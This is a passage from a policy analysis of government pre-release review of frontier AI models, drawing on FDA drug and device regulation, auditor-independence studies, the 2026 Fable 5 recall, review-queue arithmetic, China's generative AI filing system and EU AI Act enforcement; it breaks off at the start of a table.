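In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. An AI developer could create the same problem by changing a model after an auditor has examined it.

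A House committee's 2020 final report described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated. Boeing considered a delay that long potentially catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew the result, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure.

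Government employees made serious mistakes too. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, yet the agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary thought the certification system was effective overall and wanted to keep delegation. Congress kept it, but a law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual representatives, penalizes companies that interfere with them, and stops the agency from delegating the review of certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

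The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's representatives, since they would work for separate organizations and report to Commerce and the company at the same time. But they would have few customers. If a law covered five developers and a verifier worked for two of them, losing one could cost it half its income. Without lying, a verifier could try to keep a client by asking for one fewer test or accepting the company's explanation a little sooner.

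An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut pollution. Commerce could collect fees from developers, assign the verifiers and repeat some of their tests. The results may not fully apply to AI, because a second engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney, while experts still disagree about how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. Commerce would also need enough skilled staff of its own to repeat the tests.

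### Rewarding friends and punishing critics

A government body that can block a model's release could use that power to favor particular companies. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. Conner also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's responses as a condition of release. He thinks this is easy to imagine because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI".

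Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of politics. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and endangers constitutionally protected expression. Conner wants Congress to write this power into law with safeguards, and concedes that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. Londoño considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on AI companies.

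Nobody has shown publicly that officials held back a model in 2026 to punish a critic. The administration had a disputed security reason for acting against Anthropic, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. The administration's hostility toward the company makes a mixed motive plausible. Because officials published neither the evidence nor their reasons, even those who acted honestly could not prove it.

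In a June 18 letter, Democratic Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked Commerce for that information, as well as its legal authority, technical evaluations and "evidentiary thresholds" (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House on June 26 about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI later published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the reported ban may have applied only to American models.

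On August 3, five Democratic senators sent a longer list of questions to six officials, including three cabinet secretaries (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked which of the many agencies involved was responsible for evaluating models and making decisions, and how a company could present evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether outside experts could take part. If officials asked a company to modify a model and hinted that refusal could lead to export controls, the senators wanted to know what law authorized this and how officials recorded it.

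Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the administration's unpublished framework and suggested edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Officials need technical advice from developers, but these three companies could comment on rules that their smaller competitors could not read.

The White House later planned to bring in three senior officials from the center, who would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people argue that the change could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It could also make it harder for testers to report unwelcome results.

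The FDA's procedures make political interference easier to see, though they don't always prevent it. In December 2011 the agency's commissioner concluded that girls of all ages could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription, and Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her. Sixteen months later a federal judge ordered the FDA to lift the age limits and called Sebelius's decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. He could compare the two officials' reasons because both had put them on record.

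### When secrecy and speed help

Suppose testers find a series of prompts that makes a public model write working attacks on hospital software. Publishing the prompts would help attackers before the company could fix the model, and publishing a list of the vulnerable hospitals would be worse. Officials may have learned of the danger from a spy or an intercepted message. Developers also have secrets, including unreleased abilities and details of their safeguards.

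Speed is valuable for the same reason. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as officials feared in June, a month of hearings would have left hospitals and banks exposed in the meantime. A small group at the White House can also resolve a dispute between agencies quickly, and the president answers to voters for the result.

These are good reasons to keep particular facts secret for a while, but they do not justify a secret standard. An official can tell the public that a model "helps users attack industrial control systems" without publishing the prompts, and the August letter invited the administration to put sensitive answers in a classified annex. The need for secrecy also often fades. By July 1 Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocked the disputed technique and had publicly described the problem, so officials could probably have explained much of their decision by then.

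### What each check would cost in time

Published criteria take the longest to prepare. Agencies usually propose a rule, collect comments and answer them, which often takes a year or more. Congress could avoid some of that delay by writing temporary criteria into the law. Once the criteria exist, they do not delay decisions in an emergency and may speed them up, because officials do not have to argue about what counts as dangerous. A developer could aim to score just below a public limit, so the agency should keep the test questions secret and change them often.

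Officials would need hours, or perhaps a day, to write down their reasons. They could issue the order first and send a short explanation the next morning. In June, Anthropic had to work out what had prompted the letter, so a page of reasons might have shortened the 18 days its model was offline.

Deadlines limit delay but can make reviewers careless. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the analysis. An AI agency with 30 days and a dozen models would be under similar pressure. Congress could allow one extension if the agency explained in writing what it still needed to test.

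Court review need not delay an emergency order if the order stays in force while the judge considers it, though the burden of waiting then falls on the company. A judge can issue a temporary ruling within days, but a full case takes months, and a ruling does little for the company if competitors have already released better models. A law could require a hearing within two weeks and let the judge appoint a technical expert with a security clearance. The judge should ask whether the evidence supports the order, since judges are poorly equipped to run their own safety tests.

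When orders expire, officials have to review the evidence again before renewing them, as with the FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on final orders. Each renewal takes a few days of staff time, and an overworked agency may let a necessary order lapse.

Congressional override, which Conner suggests, is the slowest check and probably the weakest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a new law, and if the president who made the decision vetoed that law, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Congress could instead make any order blocking a release lapse after, say, 180 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. That would restrain a president who was misusing the power, but if a divided Congress failed to act, a dangerous model could be released.

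Officials could still have stopped Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 under any of these checks. Published criteria, prompt explanations and an expiry date would be the easiest to adopt, because most of the work they require comes before or after the emergency. They would not guarantee an independent judge. Congress can give an agency's head a fixed term, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop presidents from firing such officials. A public record of what the testers found therefore matters even if the president controls the final decision.

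### How to compare the judges

Before giving any body a veto, Congress could have researchers test the candidates. The researchers would give the same set of models, some with a harmless hidden ability, to CAISI, the NSA, a national laboratory and several private auditors. They would then compare how many hidden abilities each body found, how often it raised a false alarm and how long it took. To measure independence, they could tell some auditors that the developer would decide whether to rehire them and tell others that Commerce would. If the first group reported fewer problems, Congress would have a strong reason to stop letting developers choose their auditors.

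Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, and they will choose the auditors themselves. CAISI could check the auditors by repeating a random sample of their tests, if it had the staff and the companies allowed it.

Officials could also release CAISI's evaluation of Fable 5 from the days before the recall, with the dangerous details removed. If the testers warned of a serious threat, that would strengthen the case for trusting the executive branch with a fast, discretionary power. If they found little that other models could not do, Congress would have good reason to require officials to answer testers' findings in writing before keeping a model offline for more than a few days.

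## What waiting costs

Requiring approval can do harm even if officials never refuse a model, because people go without the model while officials review it. Nobody has measured that loss for AI. Economists have tried for fifty years to measure it for drugs and medical devices, and they still disagree about whether the FDA is too slow. One reason is that patients injured by a drug the FDA approved come forward, as do their lawyers, while patients who die without a good drug it held back seldom knew the drug existed.

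### Slower and faster drug review

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first influential estimate in 1973. He studied the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year. From 1963 to 1970, they introduced about 16 a year. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for most of the decline.

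According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, he found that the law halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and caused a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. He attributed another $50 million in consumer losses to weaker competition. He found no drop in the share of drugs that didn't work, so on his account patients got almost nothing in return.

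That last finding has not held up well. The FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman had inferred a drug's value largely from how much of it people bought, which works only if doctors and patients soon notice when a drug is useless. The before-and-after comparison is also weak, because other things changed in the 1960s. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison found that research there was also producing fewer new drugs for the money spent, though the fall was steeper in the United States. The law probably did reduce the number of new drugs, but by less than the raw before-and-after difference.

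A later change in the law let economists study the effect of faster reviews. User fees and review targets began in 1992, and the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They estimated that drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion. In health terms, the gain was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

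They weighed this against a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that later left the market for safety reasons. They called this figure an extreme upper bound because it assumed that the fees were to blame for all of those drugs and that none of the drugs had helped anyone.

The economists' estimate of the harm may still be far too low. One of the drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis medicine that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The economists counted 1,349 deaths using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but most harm from drugs is never reported there. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues had instead compared the medical records of patients in a large California health plan. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, about 44 percent of them fatal. Using the economists'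 figure of 16.2 years of life lost per death, even the low end of that range comes to about 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of what faster review saved.

An FDA official objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model full of assumptions, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even if it had collected no fees. The recalculation therefore doesn't prove that faster review did net harm, but it shows that a single bad approval can cancel years of gains from speed, and that an estimate that leaves out the worst case can mistake a net harm for a net benefit. Both problems would be worse for AI, where the worst case is larger and has not happened yet.

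Deadlines may also affect how well reviewers decide. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later left the market or needed a "black box" warning, the FDA's most severe, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. FDA staff found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many more. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, his corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005 were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

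Those percentages stand for roughly 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change the ratio considerably. The pattern may also arise because reviewers take longest over the drugs that worry them most, rather than because they rush. An AI agency could partly guard against haste by extending the deadline for a model it has doubts about, though that would further delay the model's release.

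### The price of going first

A company with a new kind of product may wait longer for approval than the companies that copy it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk medical device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than later ones. She estimated the cost of that delay at more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. The first drug in a category faces no such delay, perhaps because the FDA asks for much the same evidence for every drug.

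The delays seemed to depend on whether the FDA had written down what it wanted. Stern found little evidence that they arose because reviewers needed time to understand unfamiliar technology. The first device in a new category was slow to win approval even when it was a modified version of a familiar one. An earlier version of the research, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), drew on approvals from 1977 to 2007 and looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published formal guidance. Approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since reviewers had by then approved several devices of each kind.

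Delay probably hurts firms with little cash the most. Among makers of heart devices, financially constrained firms made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of followers. This could be because review is slow, or because pioneering work is expensive whatever the regulator does.

Frontier AI developers are nearly always in the pioneer's position, since each new model is supposed to do things that no earlier one could. Few of them are short of cash, and most bills exempt small developers, so the effect on small firms may be modest. The finding about guidance is more useful. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic still had no official explanation of why Fable 5 had gone offline when the model came back on July 1, 2026. If reviews of AI models work like reviews of devices, a published standard could shorten them without making them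 less strict.

### When more testing is worth the wait

Longer testing also benefits buyers, who learn more about what they are getting. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) measures both this benefit and the harm from delay, using monthly hospital data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. At the time, Europe required evidence that a stent was safe, while the United States also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large randomized trial.

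On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for 20 percent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 percent of those the FDA had approved. The American trials were also nearly five times as large.

While a stent was in an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and rose on average, which suggests they were learning from the results. Use of stents outside those trials showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town used these data to model the market and calculate how much testing would bring the greatest total benefit to patients and manufacturers. The optimum was 16 or 17 months more than Europe required, which was statistically indistinguishable from American policy. They note that this contrasts with Peltzman's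 conclusion, though he studied a different product and period.

The more interesting results for AI come from changing the assumptions. Each range in the table runs from a version where high testing costs keep some stents off the market to one where they don't.

| Assumption | Best length of testing beyond Europe's rules | Gain in total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated for stents | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
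| Quality of new stents twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
| No older stents on the market | 7–8 months | 3.7–5.4% |
| Trials five times as precise | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |
| Trials one-fifth as precise | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |

A trial that reveals little isn't worth waiting for, even when the product is very uncertain. An excellent trial is very valuable, but it can be shorter. The case for a long AI review therefore depends on whether a third month of testing would reveal much that the first month did not.

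Grennan and Town also found that doctors learned practically nothing from using a stent after it went on sale, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If learning after release had been free and as good as a trial, extra testing beforehand would have been pointless and total benefit would have risen by up to 18 percent. A company that hosts an AI model can learn much more from its logs than a stent maker could from hospitals in 2010. That favors a short review followed by close monitoring, at least for harms the company can notice and stop in time.

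The study has limits as a guide to AI regulation. Both regions required basic safety tests, so it measures the value of requiring extra proof that a stent works, not the effect of dropping those tests. The buyers were specialists who followed the research. A bad stent hurts the patient who receives it, but a dangerous AI model can hurt people who never used it. Grennan and Town warn against applying their numbers carelessly to other products.

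### How long a model stays in front

Seventeen months would be far too long for an AI review. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, for about a year. Another model took the lead in February 2024, and the leader has since changed 17 times. The median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), a post by a technology investor, gives an average of 41 days.

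凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, an average of one every 19 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were each the newest Opus for about two months.

The table shows three periods as a share of the time a model stays in the lead: the 30 days in President Trump's June order, the 45 days in Senator Warner's bill, and the 90 days in an early draft of the order.

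| Estimate of time in front | 30-day review | 45-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days (average, Tunguz) | 73% | 110% | 220% |
| 49 days (median, Epoch index) | 61% | 92% | 184% |
| 58 days (gap between Opus versions) | 52% | 78% | 155% |

These percentages describe a developer's loss only if its rivals do not have to wait. Suppose company A finishes a model on day 0 and company B finishes a better one on day 49. If both face a 45-day review, A releases on day 45 and B on day 94, so A still leads for 49 days. If B is exempt or foreign, it can release on day 49, and A leads for four days.

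The review may also overlap with work the company would have done anyway. If a developer already spends 30 days on its own final tests and gives officials the model when those tests begin, a 45-day review would add only 15 days. A model remains useful after it is no longer the best available, though customers move on quickly. In *Teams are moving to new models*, Cawley (2026) reports that Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, found that a model's use among its customers had a half-life of six weeks. Software developers can switch models more easily than most users, so hospitals and banks would probably switch more slowly.

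When every developer waits, users bear the cost because they always work with slightly older technology. That cost is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the speed of improvement. Suppose the yearly value of having the best available model grows by $20 billion every year. A permanent 45-day lag then costs $20 billion × 45/365, or about $2.5 billion a year, and a 90-day lag costs twice as much.

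If a disaster costs $2 trillion, as in the earlier examples, a 45-day review would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by about one in 800. If AI's value to users is growing ten times as fast as the examples assume, the review would have to lower the chance by one in 80. People who expect the most from AI tend to give higher estimates of both the cost of waiting and the size of the disaster, which helps explain why they are found on both sides of the argument.

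### The line outside the agency

An agency would rarely have just one model to review. The average number under review equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each review takes. With 30 models a year and 45-day reviews, that is 30/365 × 45, or about 3.7. Thirty is a reasonable guess for American developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone released flagships at a rate of about 19 a year over a 265-day period. The ten main Chinese developers released at least 28 more models in that period. If those needed American approval too, the average would be about 8.5.

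Four teams would be too few to handle an average of 3.7 models under review at once, because releases are not evenly spaced. In April, four Chinese developers released flagships within five days. Suppose models arrive at random and each team reviews one at a time, taking exactly 45 days. With four teams, a model would wait about 63 days on average in the long run for its review to start. With five teams the wait falls to about eight days, and with six to about two. These figures are probably too low, because real releases cluster more than random ones.

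Going from four teams to six would shorten the average wait by about two months per model, though the spare capacity would look wasteful in a budget because six teams would be idle nearly 40 percent of the time. The 43 people CAISI could afford in 2026 would make six teams of seven, leaving one person for all other work.

A statutory deadline can leave out the time applicants spend waiting for a reviewer. Europe has tightened its device rules since Grennan and Town's study, and the median device now takes 19 to 22 months from application to certificate, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. A substantial share of that time goes to steps before the review starts and after it ends, none of which involve technical assessment. These figures come from a voluntary industry survey that nobody has independently audited. Even so, a drafter setting a 45-day limit should start the clock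 when the developer submits a complete file, whether or not a reviewer is free.

### When an update needs a new review

The agency's workload depends heavily on whether an update counts as a new model. Suppose each of the 30 models gets two significant updates a year, which makes 90 applications in total. If every update needs a full 45-day review, an average of about 11 reviews are under way at once. If updates need only ten days, the average falls to about 5.3.

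The FDA sorts changes to an approved drug by how much they could affect its quality, safety or effectiveness. The maker needs approval before making a major change, such as a new formula. For some moderate changes, the maker notifies the agency and can go ahead after 30 days if the agency doesn't object. For others, including a stronger safety warning on the label, it can go ahead as soon as it files the notice. The maker lists minor changes in an annual report. For AI software in medical devices, the FDA also accepts a plan describing the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. The maker then needs no new application for changes that follow the plan.

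An AI law would need a similar immediate route for fixes such as the classifier Anthropic trained during the Fable 5 recall. If every change needed a full review, a company with a similar fix for a deployed model would have to leave its customers with the weaker safeguard for another 45 days. Developers might also delay small fixes to submit them together, which would leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

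A company might describe a more capable model as a minor update to avoid full review. To guard against this, the developer could run a fixed set of capability tests on each update and send it for full review if any score rose by more than an agreed amount. This check would be only as reliable as the tests, but it would allow quick release of updates that just strengthen safeguards.

Delay can also keep people on a less safe model. Holding back GPT-6 Astra for 45 days, for example, would have left customers with a predecessor that was much less resistant to jailbreaks. But Astra was also much better at hacking, so the net effect of a delay is hard to judge. Drug reviewers face a milder version of this problem when an older medicine has worse side effects than the one they are considering.

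### What the 2026 holds cost

Fable 5 was on sale for three days and then offline for 18, more than a third of a model's typical stay at the top. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, about a quarter of it. There is no good public estimate of what either company lost. For every $1 billion a model would have earned in a year, 18 days of revenue is about $49 million and 12 days is about $33 million.

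Those are probably upper limits on the immediate loss. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so many customers could switch to an older Claude and keep paying. OpenAI still had some customers for GPT-5.6, and the rest could keep using its earlier models. The longer-term effect is harder to estimate. Tunguz estimates that even the most loyal groups of customers shrink to about 40 percent of their original size within five months. A developer that loses the first weeks after a launch therefore loses part of the period when a model earns the most. But customers who leave that easily can also come back for the next release.

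Customers suffered harm that would not appear in either company's accounts. The shutdown of Fable 5 gave businesses almost no time to move their work to another model, check that their instructions still produced good results and warn their own users. After Fable 5 returned, programmers had more harmless requests refused. A recall hurts customers more than a delay of the same length before release, because it breaks things they have already built. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which limited the damage. The same order six months after a launch could have been far more disruptive.

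The two holds are therefore weak evidence of what a scheduled review would cost. Companies can plan around a known 30-day wait by starting the review earlier and telling customers when to expect the model, but an order that takes effect the same evening gives them no time to plan.

### What a delay can buy

Delaying a release is most valuable when somebody uses the time, as defenders could with their early access to Mythos Preview. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders who have the model fix half of the remaining flaws each month. They fix 500 in the first month, 250 in the second and 125 in the third. Other users lose about as much in each month of delay, but the third month gives only a quarter as much protection as the first. The real rate of repair may be quite different, but defenders would presumably fix the easy and urgent flaws first,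 so the benefit should fall over time in much the same way.

This benefit disappears if defenders have to wait as well. The June letter also cut off the organizations that were using Mythos 5 for defensive work, so for two weeks the hold did not protect anyone who depended on their fixes. A limited release is better for defenders than a complete ban, but it leaves out every small software company that isn't a trusted partner. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect a hospital that has no staff to install the patch.

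Delay also gives testers time to finish an experiment with worrying early results, as in the example of a danger found on day 29, and gives companies that sell synthetic DNA time to update the software that screens their orders. These are one-time gains, and each comes from a pause with a specific purpose. It would be reasonable to require officials to state that purpose before they extend a pause.

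The harm from withholding a model also depends on what the model is good for. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on the costs of FDA regulation, concludes that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits", because each month of the pandemic did so much damage. If a new model offered the best hope of repairing a weakness that attackers were already exploiting, holding it back for a routine 45 days could do more damage than releasing it. Delaying a model that writes slightly better advertisements would do little harm. An approval law could provide for priority review, as drug law does, but someone would have to decide which models deserved it, and every developer would apply.

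### Which findings carry over

The dollar figures from medicine do not apply to AI models because they depend on drug prices, patents and diseases with known death rates. Drug reviewers also measure delay in months or years, while a leading AI model may be overtaken within weeks. The studies compare benefits and harms among patients, so they are of little use for a product whose worst harm falls on people who don't use it.

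The findings about how agencies work are a better guide. Clear guidance probably shortens reviews, and the first companies to submit a new kind of product probably wait longer without it. A tight deadline may lead to worse decisions, though the evidence for that is thin. Testing justifies a delay only when it reveals something, and an agency that is good at monitoring products after release needs less testing beforehand. The Vioxx dispute gives both sides reason for caution, because the answer depended on how completely the harm from that one product was counted.

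An agency could learn fairly quickly how long its reviews delay AI models by recording four dates for each one: when the developer would have released it without a review, when the file was complete, when a reviewer began and when the decision came. The first date is the hardest to trust, because a developer could exaggerate the delay by claiming it had been ready earlier. Internal launch plans written before the review would help the agency check that claim.

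The Fable 5 recall is already a natural experiment. Researchers could compare companies that relied on Fable 5 with similar companies that relied on another developer's model, looking at how much software each group finished, or how many flaws each fixed, between June 12 and July 1. Services that pass requests to several developers' models could show where Fable 5's traffic went and how much of it came back. If the first group barely slowed down, a delay of a few weeks does little harm as long as older models remain available.

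To measure the benefit, officials would need to know how many flaws defenders fixed during a limited release and how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit. The agency could also randomly assign low-risk models to a 15-day or 45-day review. If the longer reviews found no more problems than the shorter ones, Congress could cut the wait for such models by a month without losing any safety that the tests could detect.

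## Rules and rivals outside the United States

A developer loses little ground during a review if its rivals have to wait too, but Chinese companies would not have to wait for an American agency. Critics of a veto therefore argue that it would give China the lead. China has had its own pre-release check since 2023, while the European Union lets companies release a model first and can act against it afterward.

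### China's filing system

China's interim rules, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a government filing before it opens certain generative AI services to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, a description that fits almost any popular chatbot. Research and in-house use are exempt.

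The process has four steps:

1. The company assesses its own service against official security requirements, or hires someone to do so.
2. It sends the results to the cyberspace office in its province, which checks the file and can try out the service.
3. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, makes the final decision and adds the service to a public register.
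4. The company displays the model's name and filing number to users.

In China, an app that calls a model already on the register needs only a lighter registration with the local office. Anyone who fine-tunes a model or runs their own copy has to file in full, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* The procedure, which officials call a filing, works much like approval. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says regulators may take down services that have not filed, and app stores must check compliance before they list a service.

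According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the requirements issued in February 2024 cover training data, the model and the company's security measures. In practice, the tests mostly cover what the model says. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, on subjects such as subverting the state, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set of questions that it should answer. The document mentions long-term dangers such as self-replication and help with weapons, but sets no pass mark for them.

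The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025. The latest count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of October 31, 2026. Companies completed 133 filings in September and October, nearly three times as many as in January and February.

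It is harder to find out how long a company waits. The notices count completed filings but do not give application dates, refusals or withdrawals. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, more than five months later. That gap is probably a poor guide to the usual wait, because officials were still writing the rules for most of it.

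China's experience shows that a country can require a check before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry. At least 28 flagship models came out there in about nine months of 2026, though nobody knows how many there would have been without the rule. The register covers services of every size, and few of them are at the frontier. The notice for September and October lists only one change to an existing filing, so most model updates probably don't go through the full process again.

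The system also provides little evidence about whether officials can screen for catastrophic risks quickly. A censor can ask a chatbot hundreds of political questions in an afternoon, while a tester may need weeks to learn whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen. Chinese models can do well on political tests but badly on tests for catastrophic risks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

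### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice normally send a safety report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, by the time they launch, but do not have to wait for an answer. Commission guidelines from 2025 encourage developers to talk to the office during training, partly so that they can launch on time.

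The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), officials can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The corrective measures include restricting a model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). These powers are closest to the emergency orders in the US bills.

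So far, the reported uses of these powers are all requests for information. The AI Office sent the first requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, and the questions dealt with safety and copyright (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions about the summer's break-ins because the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

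Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may struggle to build the case for a recall. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than the 43 that CAISI's budget could pay for. Four months of letters are too little evidence to show whether this approach prevents harm or slows anyone down.

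### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time. If the best Chinese model today scores as well as the best American model did in May, the gap is the time since May.

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about four to eight months. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A Mozilla report put the gap for Chinese open-weight models at four months (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

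The gap between Chinese and US models varies by skill. Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that visitors see (Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). A week later, the British and American testers found it far behind the best US models at hacking. The hacking gap is more relevant to a veto aimed at dangerous abilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates that gap at six to seven months, based on the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

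Some reports instead give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 percent difference in performance in June, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference at about 3 percent by October. These figures are hard to compare with the length of a government review, because gaining a few points on a benchmark can take a week or a year.

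Chinese models may now fall further behind. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Export controls could therefore change the gap by more than a 45-day review would.

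The table compares three estimates of the gap with the review periods proposed in Washington.

| Estimated gap | 30-day review | 45-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
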